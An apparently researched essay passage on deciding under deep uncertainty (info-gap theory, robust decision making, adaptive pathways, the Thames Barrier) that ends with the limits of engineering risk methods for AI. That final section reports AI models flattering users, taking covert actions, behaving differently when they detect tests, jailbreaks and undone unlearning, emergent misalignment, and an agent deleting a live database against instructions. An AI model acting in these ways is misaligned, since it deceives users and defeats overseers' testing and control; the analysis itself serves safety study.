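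Sniedovich also shows how much the most robust choice can depend on the estimate. An investor divides money between two securities and needs a final value of at least 10 per unit invested. If she estimates final values of 16 per unit for the first security and 14 for the second, the most robust choice is to put 60 per cent in the first. With estimates of 10 and 20, it is to put nothing in the first, and with 20 and 10, everything. He argues that she does not face severe uncertainty if she has good reason to trust her estimate, and that otherwise she should not build the analysis around it. In *Fooled by Local Robustness*, Sniedovich (2012) calls such methods "utterly unsuitable" for problems with a poor estimate and a vast range of possibilities.

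Ben-Haim (2010) replied to Sniedovich, without naming him, in a list of frequently asked questions. He says the analysis isn't local, because the sets around the estimate keep growing, usually without limit. He agrees that a different estimate will usually lead to a different decision, but denies that the analysis therefore assumes the estimate is right, since its purpose is to find out how wrong the estimate can be. The council still has to judge how much robustness is enough.

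Sniedovich (2013), in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, answers that the method measures only the size of the safe region around the estimate, not how wrong the estimate can be. The floating barrier shows that he is right, since its robustness is 10 centimetres, but the estimate could be wrong by 1.5 metres and the barrier would still work.

But the objection matters much less for some problems than for others. Having no barrier and building the extendable one can each fail only if the sea rises too far, so changing the estimate to 20 or 40 centimetres would not change how they rank. The extendable barrier is also acceptable at every rise at which having no barrier is, so it is at least as likely to succeed, whatever the probabilities are. Ben-Haim refers to "proxy theorems", which state conditions under which greater robustness always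 means a greater chance of success. When these conditions hold, the council can choose the policy most likely to succeed without knowing how likely that is. The floating barrier doesn't meet them, because it fails at rises in the middle of its range. To rely on a proxy theorem, a council has to know where its policies would fail, and under deep uncertainty it may not.

The two men also disagree over whether info-gap theory is new. Sniedovich proves that it is a form of maximin. In his version, the council chooses a policy and a distance *α* together, and scores *α* if the policy is acceptable at every value within that distance and zero if it is not. Making the worst score as large as possible then gives the most robust policy. Ben-Haim replies that the two methods can't be the same because they can lead to different decisions. If the council knows that the rise will not exceed 100 centimetres,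 maximin applied to the costs leads to the high barrier, but info-gap theory with a cost limit of 80 million leads to the extendable one. Both claims are true, because Sniedovich applies maximin to the score and Ben-Haim applies it to the cost, and neither claim affects whether the council should trust the result.

Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013), in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, reviewed how ecologists use the method and shared the worry about local analysis and sensitivity to the estimate. They add that users choose the scale of error arbitrarily. If the council were unsure about both the sea and the storms, for instance, it would have to decide how many centimetres of rise count as an error equal to one extra storm a year. Hayes and colleagues also found that ecologists applied the method almost exclusively to uncertain numbers within a model. The ecologists usually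 ignored doubts about the model's structure and about whether the numbers depend on each other, which can be just as severe. These are failings in how people use the theory, but they suggest that using it has not led people to think very broadly about deep uncertainty.

### Does the choice of futures smuggle in probabilities?

RDM relies much less on a single estimate, but the analysts still have to decide which futures to simulate. Suppose they call a policy acceptable when its regret is at most 20 million. According to the table of regrets, having no barrier is then acceptable if the rise is low, the extendable barrier if the rise is medium or high, and the high barrier only if the rise is high.

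If low, medium and high sea-level rise each make up a third of the simulated futures, the extendable barrier is acceptable in two-thirds of them, more than any other option. But if the analysts simulate 700 futures with a low rise, 200 with a medium one and 100 with a high one, having no barrier is acceptable in 700 and the extendable barrier in only 300. The ranking changes only because the mix of futures changed, since the sea and the costs are the same. The mix therefore affects the choice as a probability distribution would, although nobody has defended it as one.

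Sampling futures evenly does not solve this, because futures spaced evenly by centimetres of sea-level rise will not be spaced evenly by tonnes of greenhouse gas, and neither spacing is obviously neutral. Counting acceptable outcomes is equivalent to treating all outcomes as equally likely and giving each a value of 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it is not. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta, who wrote a classic 1972 paper on robustness, acknowledged this connection themselves.

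Another option is to count probability distributions instead of futures, and prefer the policy whose expected cost is acceptable under the most distributions. Savage objected to this too. If a councillor thinks *p* is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 20 per cent, the average is 11 per cent, so she has a single probability after all and can use it to calculate expected costs.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that defenders of RDM could reply that the evidence may be too limited to make any single probability correct. The set of distributions would then represent the councillor's incomplete opinion rather than candidates for the truth, and counting the distributions would not give the probability that one of them is right. But Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that this reply will persuade everyone, and they note that writers on RDM often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct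 ones exist. The reply also does not defend the more common practice of counting futures, because exactly one future will happen.

I think this objection succeeds against using RDM to rank policies by counting, but not against everything people do with it.

The percentages in the town's example depend on the mix of futures, but the 6 per cent threshold does not, because it follows from the costs. The councillors need only agree on whether the chance of a high rise is above or below 6 per cent. This is still a judgement about probability, but people can often agree on it when they cannot agree on an exact number.

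The range of futures is harder to defend. If the analysts stop at a rise of one metre, they treat a rise of two metres as impossible, even though it might make either barrier fail completely. They can extend the range of any factor they have thought of, but the simulations will omit any factor missing from the model.

### Is satisficing justified?

Simon's own reason for satisficing was that searching takes time and effort. A man selling his house may accept the first offer above a certain price, because a better one may be slow to arrive or never come. Mogensen and Thorstad argue that this reason doesn't apply to RDM. Analysts do search for new policies, but they apply the satisficing rule to policies they can compare side by side.

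Settling for a "good enough" policy is harder to justify when a clearly better one is available. Suppose two firms offer to build the same high barrier, one for 100 million and the other for 115 million. If the limit is 120 million, both offers are good enough in every future, and a council that only satisfices may take the more expensive one. Mogensen and Thorstad propose treating robust satisficing as a minimum requirement, so that the council can also reject any policy that is worse than another in every future.

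They also suggest a better argument for satisficing, based on voting, which treats each probability distribution consistent with the evidence as a voter. Martin Starr's 1966 "domain criterion" amounts to plurality voting, in which each voter backs the one policy with the best expected result. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which each voter may back every acceptable policy.

Approval voting handles similar options better than plurality voting does. Suppose 60 of 100 voters prefer the extendable barrier and 40 prefer no barrier. The extendable barrier wins under plurality voting. Then an engineer points out that the town could build it in either steel or concrete, and the 60 votes split evenly. The no-barrier option now wins with 40 votes to 30 for each version, although nobody's opinion of barriers has changed. Under approval voting, the 60 can vote for both versions. This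 matters for policy because analysts can divide almost any option into as many versions as they like.

The advantage disappears if what counts as acceptable depends on which options are available, as it does when analysts measure regret. The town's minimax regret choice also depends on the available options. Suppose somebody proposes a deep harbour that would cost 160 million with a low rise and 130 million with a medium one, but only 15 million with a high one, because large ships could then use it and pay fees. The lowest possible cost under a high rise falls from 100 million to 15 million. The worst regrets become 385 million for no barrier, 95 million for the extendable barrier, 90 million for the high barrier and 150 million for the harbour. Adding the harbour to the options makes the council switch from the extendable barrier to the high one, even though it won't build the harbour.

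Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed limit to one based on regret, particularly for catastrophes. If the Earth were about to become uninhabitable and no policy could have prevented it, the regret would be zero, even though the outcome would be a catastrophe. Lempert and colleagues defend regret by arguing that decision-makers don't want to look foolish when their choice is later compared with what they could have done. That is true of politicians, but it gives the people who live behind the barrier little reason to favor a limit based on regret.

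A fixed limit ignores how far a policy misses it. If the limit is 105 million and the rise is high, the extendable barrier misses by 5 million and having no barrier misses by 295 million, but each counts as one failure. Mogensen and Thorstad also caution that even if approval voting is better than plurality voting, another voting method that needs no limit may be better than both, in which case the argument would not support satisficing.

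### Do the rules agree?

For the town, the rules lead to every possible choice:

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Expected cost, with *p* below about 6 per cent | No barrier |
| Expected cost, with *p* between about 6 and 84 per cent | Extendable barrier |
| Maximin | High barrier |
| Minimax regret | Extendable barrier |
| Acceptable in the most futures, limit of 105 million | High barrier |
| Acceptable in the most futures, limit of 80 million | Extendable barrier |
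| Info-gap, estimate of 30 centimetres and limit of 80 million | Extendable barrier |

Measures of robustness can also disagree in real planning. McPhail and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, compared them on water supply in Adelaide, the operation of an Italian lake and flood protection on a river modelled on the Rhine. They trace the disagreements to differences between the measures, such as whether each uses regret or absolute performance and how much weight it gives to bad futures.

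Whether a policy counts as robust depends partly on how cautious someone decides to be, and calling it robust can hide that decision. Trying several decision rules helps. The extendable barrier does well under most of them, and under maximin it loses to the high barrier by only 10 million. A council has little reason to insist on the high barrier if it could absorb an extra 10 million, but it might have reason to if the extra amount would ruin it.

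### Do these methods improve decisions?

Lempert and colleagues wrote in 2006 that the claim that robust decision making (RDM) helps people make better decisions "must be empirically tested". A record of real successes would be the best test, but Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the method is young and its effects will take decades to appear. They add that the well-documented failures of traditional forecasting do not show that RDM in particular is the right replacement.

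Experiments are quicker, but there have been few, even on ordinary scenario planning, which is much older. Phadnis et al. (2017) searched the literature and found only three experiments on how it affects managers' judgement, all with students as subjects. Two tested whether scenarios changed people's confidence and reached opposite conclusions. The third found that scenarios made people less sensitive to how a problem was worded and led them to rate their own decisions more highly, which doesn't show whether the decisions were better. A field study found that companies using scenario planning grew faster, but growing companies may have more money to spend on planning.

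In the most relevant experiment, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017, *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and a great deal of uncertainty. Everyone used a computer tool to explore a large set of options, but one group's tool presented uncertainty as scenarios and the other's as forecasts. The scenario group was significantly more likely to choose strategies that did well across the full range of uncertainties, apparently because its members paid more attention to the worst futures.

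Columbia University's *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, which describes the project, refers to earlier work suggesting that scenarios help people restructure a decision by designing additional, more adaptive options. The researchers had set out to test this broader idea, but in the experiment both groups explored the options in much the same way and differed only in what they chose.

The result is good evidence that how analysts present uncertainty can change people's choices. It is weaker evidence that the choices improve, because a robust strategy is better only if robustness is the right goal, which is the point in dispute. Focusing more on the worst futures moves people towards maximin, and for the town that could mean paying 60 million extra to guard against a loss of 10 million. A more demanding experiment would run each group's chosen strategy in a simulated fishery, under conditions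 picked by someone who had no part in designing the tool, and compare the fish stocks and catches.

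## When can adapting and recovering replace prediction?

The extendable barrier did well under most of the decision rules because it let the council put off part of the decision. The council can build the low wall now, watch the sea, and pay for a higher wall only if it needs one. It can do this without forecasting the sea level in 2100, as long as it notices the rise in time and is still able to raise the wall.

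### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The social control of technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge (1980) explained why people often fail to change course in time. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

More research at the start helps only up to a point. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that young technologies are still changing, and that their effects become clear only after people have deployed them widely and built other things around them.

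Chlorofluorocarbons are an example of the dilemma. Chemists introduced these gases around 1930 as a safe substitute for poisonous refrigerants, when nobody had reason to worry about the ozone layer. By 1974, when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases could destroy ozone, manufacturers were using them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. Governments agreed to limit them in 1987, but the gases last so long in the atmosphere that the ozone layer over Antarctica will probably not recover until the 2060s. Still, governments did regain control, partly because a few large companies made most of the gases and could produce substitutes, so the dilemma is only a tendency.

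Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He advised people to choose options whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply, to monitor the effects closely, and to keep other options open. A country that is unsure about a new kind of power station could build several small ones over ten years instead of a single huge one. If the design turns out to be bad, the country can stop after the second.

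Flexible options usually cost more, though. Small power stations may produce more expensive electricity, and the town's extendable barrier costs 30 million more than no barrier if the sea hardly rises. A decision that is technically easy to reverse can also be politically difficult to undo, because the owners of the power stations will resist closing them. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, re-examine Collingridge's work with such questions of accountability and public involvement in mind.

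### Adaptive pathways

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, turn this kind of advice into a planning procedure. They illustrate it with the IJsselmeer, a Dutch lake that supplies much of the country with fresh water in dry summers. The procedure has ten steps:

1. Define success. For the lake, this means no floods, no harm to nature, and a water shortage at most once in ten years, for the next century.
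2. Compare that target with what would happen under existing policy in a range of futures.
3. List possible actions, such as storing more water or growing crops that tolerate salt.
4. Work out when each action would stop being good enough.
5. Draw a map of the possible sequences of actions.
6. Choose a few preferred routes, which may suit people with different values.
7. Decide what to monitor, and prepare actions to keep each route on course.
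8. Write the plan. It sets out what to do now, what to do now so that later options stay open, and what can wait.
9. Carry out the immediate actions.
10. Keep monitoring, and start the next action when the agreed signal comes.

Step 4 separates an action's "tipping point" from its "sell-by date", which a forecast combines. The tipping point is the set of conditions under which the action no longer meets the target, such as a certain demand for water. The sell-by date is when those conditions arrive, which differs from one future to another. Planners need only a rough date. Haasnoot and colleagues first estimated that existing policy for the lake would suffice for about 30 years, but newer model results suggested about 50.

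The map in step 5 looks like a metro map. Each action is a line that ends at its tipping point, and interchanges show where planners can switch to another action. In one illustration, existing policy fails after four years, and four actions can replace it. Actions A and D work for a century in every scenario, and Action C does in all but one. Action B lasts only about five years, so planners who choose it must soon switch again. A scorecard beside the map lists the costs and side effects of each route.

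In step 7, planners choose signposts and triggers. A signpost is a quantity they watch, such as the area of farmland that needs irrigation, and a trigger is the value at which an agreed action starts. Because a new sluice takes years to build, the trigger has to be reached well before the tipping point.

Robust Decision Making tests policies against many futures, and the pathways method adds an order and a timetable for carrying them out. The timetable made the immediate decision about the lake much easier, because raising the water level by about a metre would be a large and disputed project that the Dutch would not need before 2080. Until then, they can stop people from building where the water would go and use water more efficiently. People who disagree about the climate or the role of government can still agree on those steps.

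Haasnoot and colleagues tested the method on a simplified version of the problem and relied heavily on expert judgement. They acknowledge that nobody can prove the worth of a planning method in the short term.

### The Thames Barrier

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, running since 2012, uses the same approach for London. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London, closes when a storm pushes unusually high water up the estuary. Walls along the river hold back ordinary high tides. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reports that these defences protect 1.42 million people. The barrier can protect central London against a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year.

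The planners' initial central estimate was that extreme water levels would rise 90 centimetres by 2100. Their worst plausible case was 4.2 metres, which they later reduced to 2.7. They then worked out how much of a rise each measure could handle. Raising smaller defences would be enough at first. After a rise of 60 to 70 centimetres, operators could rotate the gates beyond their usual position to gain height. Improving the existing barrier would protect against a rise of about 2.3 metres, and 4.2 metres would require a permanent dam with locks. The plans for different amounts of rise are the same up to 50 centimetres, so planners with very different forecasts could agree on what to do first.

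According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the heights to which the defences must rise stay fixed, and only the deadlines move. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes the first full revision of those deadlines:

| Task | Deadline in 2012 | Deadline since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
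| Decide what follows the existing barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |

The upstream deadline moved partly because the agency adopted a higher projection of sea-level rise and a higher estimate of current spring tides. The decision about the barrier moved because the agency concluded that planning and approval would take longer than it had allowed for, although it still expected to need the new option in 2070.

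The agency watches ten indicators, and some are much easier to interpret than others. Mean sea level at Southend rose by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 a year between 1990 and 2018, a clear acceleration. River flows have mostly increased over 30 years, but the agency cannot yet tell whether the increase is due to chance.

The number of times the barrier closes is also hard to interpret. The agency wants to keep the average below 50 a year, because frequent closures leave too little time for maintenance. Up to 2020 the barrier had closed about five times a year on average, but it closed 50 times in the year from mid-2013. Nine years with 5 closures and one with 50 average 9.5, so one stormy winter can nearly double the average for a decade. The agency found no statistically significant trend. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes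 a model that projects future closures, so the agency is again relying on a forecast for this indicator.

The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) lists a summary of the next monitoring review, added in August 2026. That month, the Financial Times reported that the Thames Barrier may need replacing early, at a cost of at least £20 billion, according to the IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted*. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, adds that senior agency officials put the replacement date between 2050 and 2060, because storms have made operators use the gates more than expected and the structure is wearing out faster.

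This is a press report, not a revised plan. If it is right, an option that must be operating between 2050 and 2060 would have to be chosen between 2020 and 2030, because the current timetable allows 30 years between choosing an option and having it in operation. e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood* quotes the hydrologist Hannah Cloke, who criticises a "wait-and-see attitude" and notes that London got its barrier 31 years after the flood of 1953. The agency replies that deciding by 2040 leaves enough time to have a barrier working by 2070. That answers her criticism only if the existing barrier lasts until 2070.

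### Recovering after a surprise

A signpost helps only with changes that somebody thought to watch for. Resilience, the ability to keep going or recover quickly after a shock, can help even when nobody foresaw the cause. It usually depends on redundancy, slack, containment and fast repair.

The shipping company Maersk needed all four in June 2017, when a destructive program called NotPetya spread through its computers. The journalist Andy Greenberg later reconstructed what happened. Maersk had redundancy, with about 150 servers that each held a copy of the data controlling who could use its network. But the servers were connected to each other, with little to contain the attack, and it wiped nearly all of them. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken that server offline. Staff provided slack by taking bookings by hand and through private messaging accounts. The company's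 chairman said that it reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Maersk recovered without having to predict NotPetya, though it relied on a lucky power cut.

In parts of the outer Thames Estuary, the Environment Agency relies partly on resilience. It will keep defences there at their present level and accept more frequent floods, while communities prepare emergency plans and make buildings easier to repair. This is reasonable for marshes with few houses. Recovery could not replace the Thames Barrier in central London, because a major flood there could kill people.

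### What do reliable organisations do?

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and colleagues at Berkeley studied organisations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents. They observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company with a nuclear plant. When work on a carrier's flight deck became hectic, rank mattered less and the people who knew most about a problem dealt with it. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Several people watched the same operation from different places, and crews trained constantly.

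They also rewarded people for admitting mistakes. In a well-known story, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. Officers diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and commended the sailor at a ceremony the next day.

The researchers chose organisations with good records, so they could not show that these habits were responsible for the records, since unsafe organisations might also train hard and watch closely. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the idea on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found a series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm. The wrong alarm rang at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots prepared to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons.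 An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

The carrier crews also had advantages that users of a new technology lack. The navy had learned from accidents that destroyed hundreds of aircraft a year in the early 1950s, and crews can usually delay a landing.

Resilience engineering, a field that took shape in the 2000s around Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and others, studies how people adapt when conditions differ from what designers expected. Its advocates argue that safety depends on how well people respond, monitor, learn and anticipate, and that it means more than an absence of accidents. For example, nurses keep a ward running despite missing equipment and confusing procedures, and managers who study only accidents don't see how they do it.

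Adapting can usefully keep work going, but it can also hide a growing danger. NASA's staff, for example, adapted to eroded O-rings by treating them as normal. Critics also say that resilience is hard to measure before a shock. Nancy Leveson, who helped edit the field's founding book, later objected to Hollnagel's emphasis on studying what goes right. She argued that engineers should remove hazards from the design so that workers don't have to compensate for them.

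### Can anything gain from shocks?

Nassim Taleb, who coined the word "antifragile", gives a test for it in *Antifragile* (2012). Let *f*(*x*) be the result of a shock of size *x*, and compare it with the average result of a smaller and a larger shock:

[*f*(*x* − *d*) + *f*(*x* + *d*)] / 2.

Something is fragile at a given level of stress if two unequal shocks that average to that level leave it worse off than two shocks at exactly that level, and antifragile if they leave it better off. Suppose a town has a sea wall one metre high. Two surges of 90 centimetres do no damage. A surge of 60 and one of 120 have the same average, but the larger one floods the town, so the town is fragile at that level. A company that rents out pumps earns nothing from the first pair and a good deal from the second, so it is antifragile.

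Taleb argues that people can detect fragility much more easily than they can predict shocks. This is true of the wall, because everyone knows its height. But a gain from small shocks can become a loss from larger ones, as when a surge reaches the pump company's own depot. Detecting fragility in a new technology therefore requires predicting how *f* behaves for shocks larger than any so far.

The people who gain may also be different from the people who lose. The aviation industry learns from each crash, but the passengers on that flight do not benefit. This kind of learning depends on each failure being small compared with the whole system and not spreading. Taleb accepts this and insists on avoiding ruin before trying to gain from anything.

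### Four conditions

These cases suggest that people can rely on adapting instead of long-range prediction if four conditions hold:

1. They can read the signpost. Waiting for certainty uses up the warning time, but reacting to every fluctuation could mean building a £20 billion barrier too early.
2. They have agreed beforehand what to do. The Thames plan has a date for choosing an option but no chosen option yet, and a trigger that merely starts an argument gives little protection.
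3. They can recover from any harm that happens before the response takes effect. Self-sustaining gene-drive mosquitoes fail this condition, because nobody knows how to recall them.
4. The warning comes early enough.

The fourth condition is an inequality. Let *W* be the time between the moment a signpost reaches its trigger and the moment the harm becomes unacceptable. Then

*W* > *T*(detect) + *T*(decide) + *T*(act).

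With CrowdStrike's faulty update, *W* was close to zero, so only recovery could help. The Thames planners have decades, and the sea rises slowly. At 3.6 millimetres a year, it rises about 11 centimetres during a 30-year project. Under the highest official projection, which averages about a centimetre a year to 2100, it would rise roughly 30 centimetres in that time. A trigger set 30 centimetres below the limit would therefore be early enough.

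A hazard that keeps doubling leaves much less room. Suppose an invasive mussel is spreading through a reservoir, and the water company needs *L* months to confirm the problem, get a permit and treat the water. If the population doubles every *D* months, it meanwhile grows by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*).

During a response time of 12 months, the population grows by a factor of about 3.3 if it doubles every seven months, and 8 if it doubles every four. If the pipes block at 8,000 mussels per square metre, the company has to start responding at about 2,400 in the slower case and at 1,000 in the faster one, when the pipes may still seem to work well.

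The company therefore still has to predict how fast the mussels will multiply over the next year, even if it doesn't need a fifty-year forecast. If it assumes the population doubles every seven months and sets the trigger at 2,400, but the population really doubles every four, the pipes will block about seven months after the trigger is reached, five months before the treatment takes effect. Getting a permit in advance might cut the response to six months. A population that doubles every four months would then grow about 2.8 times during the response, and a trigger of 2,400 would be just early enough.

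## Which assumptions of engineering risk management fail for advanced AI?

Fault trees, failure tables and repairs like CrowdStrike's depend on seven assumptions. To see how many hold for advanced AI, it helps to separate an AI product into the model and the software around it. The model is a neural network, which contains billions of numbers called weights. These are set by a training program rather than written by a person. The program adjusts the weights until the network predicts text well, then adjusts them further so that the network gives answers people approve of. The surrounding software is ordinary code that passes requests to the model, filters the answers and keeps logs. In an AI agent, it also carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as running a program or sending an email.

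| Assumption | Surrounding software | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A specification exists | Holds | Holds in part |
| The system divides into parts | Holds | Fails |
| Its behaviour is stable | Holds between updates | Holds in part |
| Tests resemble use | Holds in part | Holds in part |
| People can locate a fault and correct it | Holds | Fails |
| Analysts can model the dependence between failures | Holds in part | Holds in part, but not for rare failures |
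| The system does not react to being tested | Holds | Fails for the most capable models |

### Specification, parts and stability

Some AI tasks have a specification as clear as the one that Knight and Leveson gave their students. For general conduct, Ziosi and colleagues report that developers write detailed specifications to guide training, but that people dispute whose values these should reflect. These specifications also cannot settle every case. A worried parent and a poisoner can use identical words to ask which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. Training also rewards what people approve of, which doesn't quite match the specification, so models tend to flatter their users at the expense of the truth.

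The second assumption fails more clearly. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines, transformers and breakers, and combine their failure rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain why component failure rates do not carry over to neural networks. A network has weights and layers, but a single weight generally has no function of its own that could fail, so its row in an FMEA would be empty. Researchers have found some patterns inside networks that correspond to recognisable ideas, but they are far from having a full list of parts.

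Even a failure rate for the whole model would be less informative than a pump's, because people deliberately try to make models fail. If one in 1,000 attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous instructions succeeds, somebody who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and can then share the wording that worked. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. A fault tree also leaves out failures that nobody foresaw when it was drawn, and Wisakanto and colleagues note that an AI system can itself discover new ways to fail, such as meeting its objective by a route its designers never considered.

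They compare the assessor's task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs. This comparison is too strong for most current products, since their weights usually stay fixed between updates. But a model's behaviour may change even when its weights don't, because it also depends on everything the model reads, including the earlier conversation, stored notes and web pages. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

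### Do tests resemble use?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the update had done well in its standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery.

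Developers can test common uses fairly well by sampling real conversations, but rare and hostile uses are harder to test. Ziosi and colleagues point out that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will, and that small changes in wording can change the results. Most tests also examine one model alone, although its effects may depend on other AI systems and on the people using it.

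Wisakanto and colleagues stress that these tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. A lower bound is what engineers want for a pump, which must deliver at least a certain amount of water. For a dangerous ability they need an upper bound, and failing to elicit the ability in a test does not establish one.

Monitoring models after release fills some of the gap. But public databases of AI incidents rely largely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the cases that attracted the most attention rather than the most frequent or most serious ones.

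### Correcting a bug and retraining a model

The student who typed *i* instead of *j* could correct the mistake by changing one letter in one line.

A model that flatters people has no single line of code that developers can correct to stop it. Instead, they usually collect examples of the flattery, write or select better answers, and train the model again, which shifts its weights slightly towards the better answers. If tests then show that the model flatters people less often, developers know that the training had some effect, but not whether it will also work in situations unlike their examples.

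A model trained on human writing has learned how people threaten and blackmail each other as well as how they cooperate. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that training on human feedback makes the cooperative patterns more prominent but leaves the others in place, so coercion can return when the stakes are high and the model has few other options. They support this claim with an argument rather than an experiment, and a model need not act on every pattern it has learned.

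Experiments do support the narrower claim that training can suppress an ability without removing it. Ziosi and colleagues review "unlearning" methods, meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model. These work in most situations, but determined users can bring the knowledge back with clever prompts or a little more training. A company might therefore judge a model safe to release because of a safeguard that somebody soon undoes. Leaving the material out of the training data may work better for complex subjects such as science and engineering, but apparently not for simple tendencies such as abusive language.

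Retraining can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The retrained model gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) reversed this kind of damage with a few hundred harmless examples. But if so few examples can repair a model, a similar number might undo the repair.

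A company can sometimes avoid diagnosing a fault by going back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This doesn't work for a model whose weights it has published, because other people keep their copies.

### Shared failures

All the copies of a model share its faults, like the two identical computers that controlled the sprinkler pumps. Using different models helps less than it might seem, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

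Whether failures are independent matters because developers often use one model to check another. Suppose that a model attempts something harmful in one task in 1,000, and a second model misses one harmful action in 100. If they fail independently, a harmful action gets through once in 100,000 tasks, but if whatever misleads the first model always misleads the second, one gets through every 1,000 tasks. Developers can measure how often both models fail together when failures are common. When failures are very rare, no feasible test is long enough to measure this, and the same problem arises in testing airliner software.

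### Models that recognise tests

Wisakanto and colleagues mention in passing that testers struggle with models that can detect a test and adapt to it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models detect tests. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

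Tests are less reliable if a model behaves differently when it recognises them. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that this may happen in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

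An AI model can learn during training to tell contrived situations from real ones, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write the code that detected emissions tests.

Test results can be much weaker evidence of safety if a model can detect that it is being tested. After 1,000 test runs without a failure, engineers can normally be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. But if the model detects 90 per cent of the tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other 100 runs provide evidence about real use, and the limit rises to about 3 in 100. Testers seldom know what share of their tests a model has detected, so they usually can't make this correction. More realistic tests should reduce the problem, but a more capable model may detect subtler clues.

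### Where company practice departs from the standards

Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations, unlike the engineers at the paint warehouse, do not systematically list the possible misuses of their AI systems. Doing this well would be hard because customers adapt the same model for hospitals, banks and schools, and it is often unclear where the developer's responsibility ends and the customer's begins.

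AI companies' safety frameworks also focus more on what a model can do than on the tools and access it has. A model that can write malicious code poses a different risk on an isolated computer than on a company's main servers. Most companies decide how much risk is acceptable using capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards, rather than the likelihood and severity of harm. This is a reasonable response to missing data, since a company can test for an ability even when it can't estimate how often people would use it to do harm. However, these tests don't measure how large the risk is.

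Some developers look only at the risk their model adds to existing risk, which Ziosi and colleagues warn could let the total grow unnoticed. If each new model is allowed to add 10 per cent to the existing risk, ten models could make the risk 2.6 times as high without any of them exceeding the limit.

Companies have also begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers developed them for mature systems with well-understood hazards. A safety case for AI cannot rule out hazards that nobody has identified, and Wisakanto and colleagues note that one false claim about a model's abilities can invalidate the whole argument.

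### What still works

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit when it deleted his live database, though he had told it to make no changes. Lemkin restored the data, and Replit announced that it would separate development databases from live ones. His instruction was like a warning label, which ISO/IEC rank last among ways to reduce risk. The separation protects the live data even if the model follows none of its instructions, and ordinary programmers can write, test and repair the code that separates the databases.

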